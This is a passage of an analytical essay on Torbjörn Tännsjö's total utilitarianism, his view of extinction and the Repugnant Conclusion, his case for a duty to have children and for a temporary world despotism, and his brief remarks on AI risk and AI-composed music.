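The corresponding claim about value is harder to defend. As Algander explains, Broome used the same three options to argue that creating a happy person can't leave the value of the world unchanged. If it did, creating a person at 5 and creating a person at 10 would each be exactly as good as creating nobody. They would then be equally good, but creating a person at 10 is obviously better.

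Finally, Tännsjö describes a paradox. Suppose someone can only create A or B, and the two would be equally miserable. If they create A, then A counts and B is merely possible, so they should have created B. If they create B, they should have created A. What they ought to do therefore depends on what they actually do. Tännsjö grants that this isn't a contradiction, but a theory that makes either choice wrong, when both are equally bad, is not much use to someone deciding.

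### Deep ecology and happier successors

Deep ecologists value the variety of species for its own sake. Arne Naess and George Sessions wrote that non-human life can flourish only if the human population decreases. Some who agree think flowers, forests and insects could make up for a radical fall in human numbers.

Tännsjö considers the argument that species can't have value in themselves because they are human constructs. He rejects it because individual selves may be constructs too, as David Hume thought when he called the self a bundle of perceptions. Instead, he imagines that he dies and turns out to have been the last human. He thinks his death would be bad if he would otherwise have had many happy years, but he denies that the loss of the species would be a further misfortune in itself. He then imagines that humanity is replaced by a post-human species whose members are happier, more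 intelligent, and smaller, so that they need fewer resources. His "strong intuition" is that the disappearance of humans would then be all right, because what counts in the end is happiness and unhappiness "regardless of how it is instantiated".

The example is less effective as a reply to deep ecology than it looks. One species replaces another, so the number of species stays the same, and someone who values variety has little to regret. A better test would be a world that lost thousands of species while total happiness rose. Tännsjö would presumably accept that loss too, but many more people would find it hard to do so.

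Tännsjö calls human extinction "a sad fact" only if there is no better replacement. He doesn't say that humans ought to give way to happier successors, but this seems to follow from his theory if replacing humans would produce more total happiness, after subtracting any suffering it caused. It also seems to follow that the successors need not descend from humans or have biological bodies, as long as they can feel happiness.

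Animals count on the same terms as people. In a *Fokus* interview quoted in *Varför Tännsjö bör bli vegetarian*, Tännsjö said that boycotting meat signals that the animals shouldn't exist. If farm animals have good lives, a hedonist has a reason to want more of them, just as with people.

### A happy ending or a long continuation

Tännsjö spreads the people in the Z world of the Repugnant Conclusion over many generations, whereas most discussions treat the A world and the Z world as populations living at the same time. In his version of the A world, ten billion extremely happy people are the last humans. In the Z world, humanity continues indefinitely with lives just worth living. Tännsjö thinks we should choose the Z world if its total happiness is greater.

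He gives no other figures. Suppose each person in the last generation has 1,000 hedons, while in the other world ten billion people are alive at a time, each living 80 years with a net sum of +1.

| | Lives | Hedons per life | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy last generation | 10 billion | 1,000 | 10 trillion |
| 500 generations (40,000 years) | 5 trillion | 1 | 5 trillion |
| 1,000 generations (80,000 years) | 10 trillion | 1 | 10 trillion |
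| 12,500 generations (1 million years) | 125 trillion | 1 | 125 trillion |

The two worlds contain the same total happiness after 80,000 years. After a million years, the world of modest lives contains more than twelve times as much as the other. If it lasted the billion years or so that Tännsjö expects the sun to remain useful, it would contain about 12,500 times as much.

This version of the Z world is more attractive, since nobody has to picture a planet crammed with people. But it also makes the A world worse by ending humanity there. In *The Nonsense-On-Stilts Conclusion, Part I*, written for The Philosophers' Magazine, Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher at the City College of New York, asks why the A world has to end and how the Z world avoids running out of resources. Tännsjö can stipulate both, because it's a thought experiment. Even so, someone might prefer the Z world because they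 want humanity to continue, not because its total happiness is greater. The 2015 essay adds another distraction by suggesting that the happy people are selfish for "not letting anyone succeed them". If an asteroid killed them, nobody would be to blame, yet the totals would be the same.

In the row for 500 generations, these motives lead to different choices. On a total view, the happy last generation is better than 40,000 more years of modest lives, because its total is 10 trillion rather than 5 trillion. Anyone who would still choose the 40,000 years isn't going by the total. By the test Tännsjö applied to the blue whales, such a person is really concerned about extinction, a special feature of the example.

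According to Knutsson, Bergström thought it made no great difference whether 10 or 100 completely happy generations came after us. If each generation had ten billion people with 1,000 hedons each, Tännsjö would count a difference of 900 trillion hedons.

### Does only a total view explain the loss?

Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, since survivors of the smaller war could begin a history lasting perhaps a billion years. Tännsjö points out that Parfit gave no theory to support this, and argues that a total view supplies one.

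Tännsjö thinks the alternatives to total utilitarianism fail. If a world is judged by its average well-being, for example, adding people with terrible lives improves it when everyone else's life is even worse. On a critical-level theory with a threshold of +7, a life at +6 counts as −1, while a life of torture at −1,000 counts as −1,007. So it would be better to create one tortured person than 1,008 people at +6. The theory could instead give lives between 0 and +7 no value, but ten billion people at +1 would then be as good as ten billion at +6. Ord says that extinction would destroy humanity's potential, but Tännsjö replies that what matters is what would have happened if humanity had survived, not what could have happened.

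These arguments don't rule out every alternative. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen mentions philosophers who think people should conserve existing things of value, including humanity. On that view, extinction can be terrible even if the Repugnant Conclusion is false. Tännsjö would probably reply that anyone who wants to conserve humanity has to regret its replacement, even by happier successors, but many people would regret it. So his claim that it is "impossible" to reject the Repugnant Conclusion without becoming indifferent to extinction is too strong, though he is right that no easy adjustment to the total view avoids the problem.

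A total view isn't enough by itself to make extinction bad either. Prioritarianism and hedonistic utilitarianism are both total views, but both imply that extinction would be welcome if the sum of future wellbeing, weighted for prioritarianism and unweighted for utilitarianism, were negative. Tännsjö's 2025 statement that premature extinction would be the utmost evil therefore depends on his answer to the pessimists as well as on the Repugnant Conclusion.

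### A duty to have children

Tännsjö wrote the 2015 essay at the invitation of Dylan Matthews, an editor at the American news site Vox, who wanted philosophers to defend provocative claims in a new series, according to Mediaite's *Vox Allegedly Spikes Op-Ed for 'Implying Opposition to Abortion'*. Tännsjö argued that most people are happy on balance, that we ought to maximise happiness, and that people therefore have a moral duty to have children. Vox turned the essay down. Matthews explained that other editors feared readers would take it as an attack on abortion rights and birth control. Grist's *Are women obligated to have children?* quotes a further reason from the editor-in-chief, Ezra Klein, who didn't think the essay was convincing enough to justify telling anyone to bear child after child until menopause.

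In an interview with Richard Marshall, *The Hedonistic Utilitarian*, Tännsjö said that he had enjoyed the fuss and that he defends the right to free abortion. Defending that right is compatible with thinking that someone ought to have a child, because a utilitarian can also think that a law forcing them to would do more harm than good.

The duty Tännsjö describes has limits. He asks people to take "all easy measures", such as registering with a sperm bank or having another child when they can look after it. They should not create lives worth not living, or make existing lives worth not living. They also should not overpopulate the planet in a way that threatens humanity's future. He thinks the world is nowhere near that point if it also deals with problems such as global warming. He admits it's hard to say where the limit falls for a particular family.

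Pigliucci objects that the case of the 15-year-old undermines the duty, because a person who wants as much happiness as possible should start having children as soon as they can. Tännsjö specified that she has only one child either way, so his verdict is consistent. But Pigliucci is right about the case without that restriction, because the theory would require her to have one baby at 15 and another at 35 if that produced more total happiness. The Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *The "Repugnant Conclusion" Is Aptly Described* (2015) questions whether anyone can know that most people are happy, and whether people should make themselves much less happy for the sake of the unborn.

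Hedonistic utilitarianism counts the parents' losses. If a child's life would come to 200 hedons but raising the child would reduce the family's happiness by 300, and nobody else were affected, the parents ought not to have the child. This is a problem for Tännsjö's suggestion that a typical life comes to about +1, because a single bad night could then reduce a parent's happiness by more than the child's whole life would add. Whether the parents ought to have the child would then depend almost entirely on the child's effects on other people, including any descendants.

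Vox returned to the subject in June 2019 with an article by Matthews, "The case for adding more and more people to the Earth". Hans Georg Lundahl (2019), in the blog post *Tännsjö - one good Swede*, reproduces a passage from it that appears to be Tännsjö's. According to the passage, anyone who wants humanity to continue should want it to continue for as long as possible, and the simplest explanation is that happiness accumulates from one generation to the next.

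By 2021 Tännsjö had combined the two aims, arguing that at each moment there should be as many people as possible without endangering humanity's indefinite survival. He thinks the planet can support at least ten billion if people leave the remaining fossil fuels in the ground. The figures used above show why survival usually takes priority over population size. An extra billion people in one generation, at +1 each, add a billion hedons, while 1,000 later generations of ten billion add 10 trillion. If the larger population raised the risk of losing those generations by 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would cancel the gain.

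## How would Tännsjö protect humanity, and what has Tännsjö said about AI?

Tännsjö thinks humanity can escape threats such as global heating and nuclear war only under a world government. He used to hope that people would elect one. Since 2019 he has argued that there isn't time for this, and that the best remaining hope is a global despotism, an undemocratic world government that would deal with the emergency and later give way to democracy. He mentions AI only briefly in this work, mostly in lists of threats.

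### Why separate states can't stop global heating

The argument starts from what the American ecologist Garrett Hardin called "the tragedy of the commons" in 1968. A stable climate benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to preserve it, and no state is noticeably worse off because of its own emissions. Each state therefore does best if the others cut their emissions while it carries on as before.

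As an invented example, suppose there are 100 equal states. If one of them cuts its emissions, it gives up 10 units, and every state, including itself, gains 0.2.

| | The other 99 cut | None of the others cuts |
|---|---|---|
| This state cuts | +10 | −9.8 |
| This state doesn't cut | +19.8 | 0 |

Whatever the others do, a state is 9.8 units better off if it doesn't cut. If every state reasons this way, they all end up with 0, although they could all have had 10.

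In *Vilket är det mest realiserbara sättet att lösa klimatkrisen?* ("What is the most feasible way to solve the climate crisis?"), the political theorist Eva Erman (2025) describes the problem as one of short-term self-interest. Tännsjö (2025), in *Svar till mina kommentatorer* ("Reply to my commentators"), says the problem is worse because far-sighted self-interest leads to the same result. He is right about cases like the one in the table, where the result does not depend on impatience.

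An anonymous reviewer of *Who Cares?* raised a different objection, that a state as rich as the United States might gain by paying for the whole solution even if it received only a hundredth of the benefit. Tännsjö grants this in theory, since almost any price is worth paying to avoid extinction. But the United States would have to buy up and close fossil fuel companies in China, persuade Saudi Arabia to stop pumping oil, and watch for cheating and punish it. By that point, he says, it would be close to conquering the world. This is a good reply, but it replaces the original obstacle, that a state gains by doing nothing, with the problem that no state can enforce the bargain.

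### The elected world government

In *Global Democracy* (2008), Tännsjö argued for a world government on the grounds of peace, global justice and the environment. A state keeps the peace in its territory by holding a monopoly on force, and a world state could do the same for the planet. Tännsjö thought that neither cooperation between sovereign states nor shared sovereignty would be effective.

He proposed to pursue this goal in two ways at once. The United Nations would create a parliamentary assembly. Meanwhile, states with safe borders would give up their national defence in return for security guarantees, and put some military resources under the command of the UN Security Council. Eventually, the people of the world would directly elect a parliament, which would legislate for the globe and appoint a government in command of all military forces.

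Tännsjö wants what he calls "populist" democracy, in which the people govern themselves through a proportionally elected parliament instead of merely choosing their leaders. He thinks the Scandinavian countries already have it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, modern advocates generally favour reforming global institutions gradually over entirely dismantling the system of sovereign states. The 2008 plan was gradual too, though its goal was more radical.

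### Despotism first

Tännsjö (2019), in *Global Democracy and the Resort to Despotism*, called his own plan "overly naïve". It might have worked given several centuries, but the problem that makes a world government necessary also makes it hard to create, because no state wants to disarm until it is confident that the others will. So he reversed the order, putting world government first and democracy later.

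Tännsjö considered who might seize power. The Bilderberg Group and the World Economic Forum have neither money nor armies, and the World Bank has money but no army, so he turned to the members of the UN Security Council. The idea came to him in the spring of 2018, when he saw them meeting at Backåkra, a house in southern Sweden that had belonged to the former UN Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld. They struck him as ordinary people. They could personally collude to seize power, ideally with the tacit support of their governments. A worldwide popular movement would have to back them, but it need not include a majority. In a survey he cites, only 8% of Egyptians and 16% of Tunisians reported taking part in the protests of the Arab Spring.

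After the coup, no state could leave. Tännsjö compares this to "game over" for sovereign states, which would end free-riding because those states would no longer exist.

The weak point is the coup. The Security Council has no army, and Tännsjö expects it to rely on powerful member states. If their governments agree, they give up their sovereignty voluntarily, which he argues states won't do. If they don't agree, they can recall their ambassadors.

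Tännsjö turned the idea into a book, *From Despotism to Democracy* (2023). In the preface to the Swedish edition, *Från despoti till demokrati* (2024), he writes that the thought of despotism first made him truly sad, but that he came to see it as promising. National democracies could keep running their local affairs, though they would lose their power over war, the environment and global justice. He also points out that most people already live under despotism. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which measures democracy, found that only 13% of the world's population lived in liberal democracies in 2022.

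He presents all this as a hope, not a plan, because successful revolutions usually take everyone by surprise. His view of what might trigger one has changed. In 2019 he thought that a sudden disaster, such as the collapse of glaciers in West Antarctica, would help, but that a change spread over fifty years would lead rich countries to close their borders. In 2024 he saw an opportunity in a "deep, slow and visible" crisis.

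Andersson (2025), in *Några kritiska kommentarer på Torbjörn Tännsjös Från despoti till demokrati* ("Some critical comments"), asks why anyone should hope for despotism in particular. If, as Tännsjö says, people can hope for unlikely things, they could equally hope for a successful climate treaty, unless despotism is considerably more likely. Andersson doubts that it is, because so much could go wrong in an attempt to seize all the world's nuclear weapons. Tännsjö replies that a small group of conspirators can coordinate, and that individuals, unlike representatives of states, are free to act for the common good. This explains why conspirators might try, but not how they would get the weapons.

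Tännsjö concedes that the attempt could itself set off a nuclear war. But he thinks waiting is dangerous too, and in one example he assumes a 10% risk of nuclear war each year. The risk over ten years is then about 65%, though the mathematician Olle Häggström pointed out that this requires the annual risk to stay the same. At 1% a year, the ten-year risk would be just under 10%. A lot depends on the annual risk, which nobody knows, because a lower risk would leave more time for the democratic route.

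### How democracy would follow

In 2019 Tännsjö expected the despots to offer democracy themselves, because they would be asking people everywhere to make sacrifices, and people do so more willingly when everyone contributes and has had a vote. He borrowed a model from the political philosopher Robert Goodin, in which rulers sometimes get through a crisis by becoming accountable to more people, and accountability almost never shrinks again. Goodin's model requires an existing state to democratise, which the coup would create.

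By 2025 Tännsjö was less optimistic. He now says that the despotism is unlikely to give up power voluntarily and that people will have to fight for democracy. His example is the United States, which went through genocide and civil war and, in his view, has been a liberal democracy only since the 1970s. He recommends campaigning now for a UN parliamentary assembly. Under the despotism it could begin as a powerless advisory body, like the estates that once advised Swedish kings, and gradually gain influence.

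Tännsjö doesn't want the despots to stay, even if they succeed, because he thinks life is more pleasant in a democracy and despots tend to get worse. As an example, he contrasts the young Robert Mugabe with the old one. He also doesn't want to restore sovereign states, since the old problems would return at once.

In *Tännsjös recept för mänskligheten* ("Tännsjö's prescription for humanity"), Bergström (2025) finds it odd that a despotic regime should need popular support, since a despot can presumably ignore what people want. Despots do depend on obedient soldiers and officials, so this objection isn't decisive. But Tännsjö wants a regime strong enough to close the world's coal mines against their owners' will, yet weak enough for its subjects to overthrow later. Erman asks what should happen if the despotism permanently blocks the way to democracy.

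### Kant, Rawls and Ord

Immanuel Kant similarly feared that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a single world state would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. John Rawls followed him in rejecting a world state. In his 2019 article, Tännsjö replies that if some laws work badly over great distances, a world government should leave those matters alone, but it must handle problems no smaller government can solve. He calls it "obscene" to reject on principle something that might save humanity.

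This answers the claim about laws better than it answers the prediction of despotism, which Tännsjö has since come to share. Tännsjö (2025) says in *Précis av Från despoti till demokrati*, a summary of his book, that even enlightened despotisms tend in the long run to become, in Kant's word, soulless.

Toby Ord's objection is more serious. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord warns that giving the world a single point of control could increase total existential risk, through global totalitarianism or by "permanently locking in bad values". Tännsjö quotes this warning in *Who Cares?* and asks whether it means that we "may just as well go under". But Ord's point is that a world state might bring about a catastrophe of its own, not that extinction would be better than despotism. Tännsjö doesn't answer that point directly.

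The objection is serious even for a hedonist. In the earlier example, 1,000 future generations are worth 10 trillion hedons if each life is worth +1. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% without a world state, making the expected total 5 trillion, and 10% with one. But the world state may also lock in values so bad that each life is worth −1.

| Chance of a bad lock-in | Expected total with a world state |
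|---|---|
| 0% | 9 trillion |
| 10% | 7 trillion |
| 20% | 5 trillion |
| 30% | 3 trillion |

With these figures, the world state is a mistake if the chance of a bad lock-in is above 20%. Different figures would move the threshold, but Tännsjö needs some reason to think the real chance is below it.

His 2025 reply contains the beginnings of one. Tännsjö writes that almost all human life so far has passed under some form of despotism, and that human life is normally worth living. If a permanent world despotism were like past ones, its subjects' lives would still add to total happiness, and a hedonist should prefer it to extinction. But past despots had foreign rivals, and some of their subjects could flee abroad. A world government would have no such checks, so history is a poor guide to how bad it might become.

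Tännsjö is more interested in people who say they would rather die than live under a world despotism. The philosopher Åsa Wikforss said this in a debate with him at the 2024 book fair, perhaps as a joke. He answers that anyone who means it must take a deeply pessimistic view of human life, given how most people have lived. That may be true if extinction is the only alternative to despotism, but someone who thinks humanity has a fair chance of surviving without a despot can refuse one without being a pessimist.

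Critics also doubt that the despots would be enlightened. Erman writes that despots have rarely or never had the common good in mind when they took power. Stina Oscarson, reviewing the book in the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet*, knew of no proven case of a temporary good dictatorship succeeding. In the magazine *Fokus*, Sten Widmalm compared the plan to the Marxist-Leninist idea that a dictatorship of the proletariat leads to communism. Tännsjö dismisses the comparison and suggests that the kindest explanation is that Widmalm hadn't read the book.

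Tännsjö answers the general doubt by saying that the founders might at least begin by doing their best, as the founding fathers of the United States did. This example supports Erman's position better than his own, because the American founders divided power between branches of government and between the states and the union, and Erman proposes a federation of strong democratic states. Tännsjö is willing to keep that option open but doubts that leaders such as Donald Trump and Xi Jinping could coordinate. This objection partly misses her proposal because Xi doesn't lead a democracy, though a federation without China would leave out the world's largest emitter.

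Even well-meaning despots would have to decide who bears the burden. Tännsjö suggests that they follow the concern for the worst off that theories of justice share. Andersson objects that the theories no longer agree once future generations count, because a utilitarian could let today's poor suffer for greater happiness later. Tännsjö answers that in practice both utilitarians and followers of Rawls would make the transition as easy as possible, partly so that it succeeds, and would pass some of the burden on to later generations. In 2019, however, he wrote that even a heavy burden should be imposed on the present generation if it saves humanity. The two statements are compatible only if the gentle transition is also the one most likely to work.

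### Lifeboat ethics

If no world government comes in time, Tännsjö has one more suggestion, which he calls nasty but better than extinction. In *Who Cares?*, he imagines that the climate has passed its tipping points and that one country after another becomes uninhabitable. The last habitable country closes its borders and turns refugees away, because everyone would die if it let them in. The survivors keep humanity going until people can live on the rest of the planet again.

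The name "lifeboat ethics" comes from Hardin, who used it to argue that rich countries shouldn't help the victims of famine. Tännsjö rejects that argument because it relied on false predictions about population growth. But in the case he imagines, he thinks a total view permits the country to close its borders, because all later generations depend on the few people left.

The conclusion follows only if admitting refugees would doom everyone, and a frightened government could easily persuade itself of that too early. In 2019 Tännsjö described rich countries closing their borders as the path that leads to the end of civilisation, because it makes cooperation even harder. So closing borders, which might save humanity as a last resort, could make the other options fail if countries did it too early.

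### What Tännsjö has said about AI

In *Who Cares?*, Tännsjö says he doesn't want to claim that the climate crisis is worse than nuclear war or the risks associated with AI. He adds that many of his arguments "generalize to other threats as well", without saying which. The 2024 book mentions "runaway artificial intelligence" and genetically engineered pandemics as recent additions to the case for a world government. The 2025 reply includes artificial general intelligence in a similar list, next to bioterrorism. None of these passages explains how AI would endanger humanity or what a world government should do about it.

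His argument about the badness of extinction clearly applies to AI, since the lost happiness is the same whatever the cause. It is less clear whether the tragedy of the commons applies. A state hardly notices the effects of its own emissions, but a state that built a dangerous AI system might destroy itself along with everyone else, which gives it a selfish reason to be careful. It might still go ahead for fear of falling behind its rivals.

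Timing could also matter. In the abstract for a seminar in Oslo, Tännsjö says global heating is special because it "comes with a timeline", which makes political action possible at some last point. If an AI disaster came without warning, his hope for a last-minute rescue would be of little use.

His one longer discussion of AI is about music. Tännsjö plays the clarinet, and Tännsjö (2026), in *Kan AI komponera bra musik?* ("Can AI compose good music?"), an essay in *Fokus*, examines an argument he attributes to sceptics:

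1. All good music expresses feelings, attitudes or beliefs.
2. Only someone who has feelings, attitudes or beliefs can create music that expresses them.
3. AI has no feelings, attitudes or beliefs.
4. So AI can't produce good music.

Tännsjö thinks the conclusion follows from the premises but objects to the second one. He distinguishes what a person means by an utterance from what the utterance itself means. Someone in Italy on a hot day might ask for "aqua calda" hoping to get cold water, although the words mean hot water. If music is similar, a piece can express grief even if its composer felt none. This objection works whether or not AI has feelings, so Tännsjö can make it without taking a view on the third premise. He appears to have made no public statement on superintelligence or on whether a machine could be conscious.
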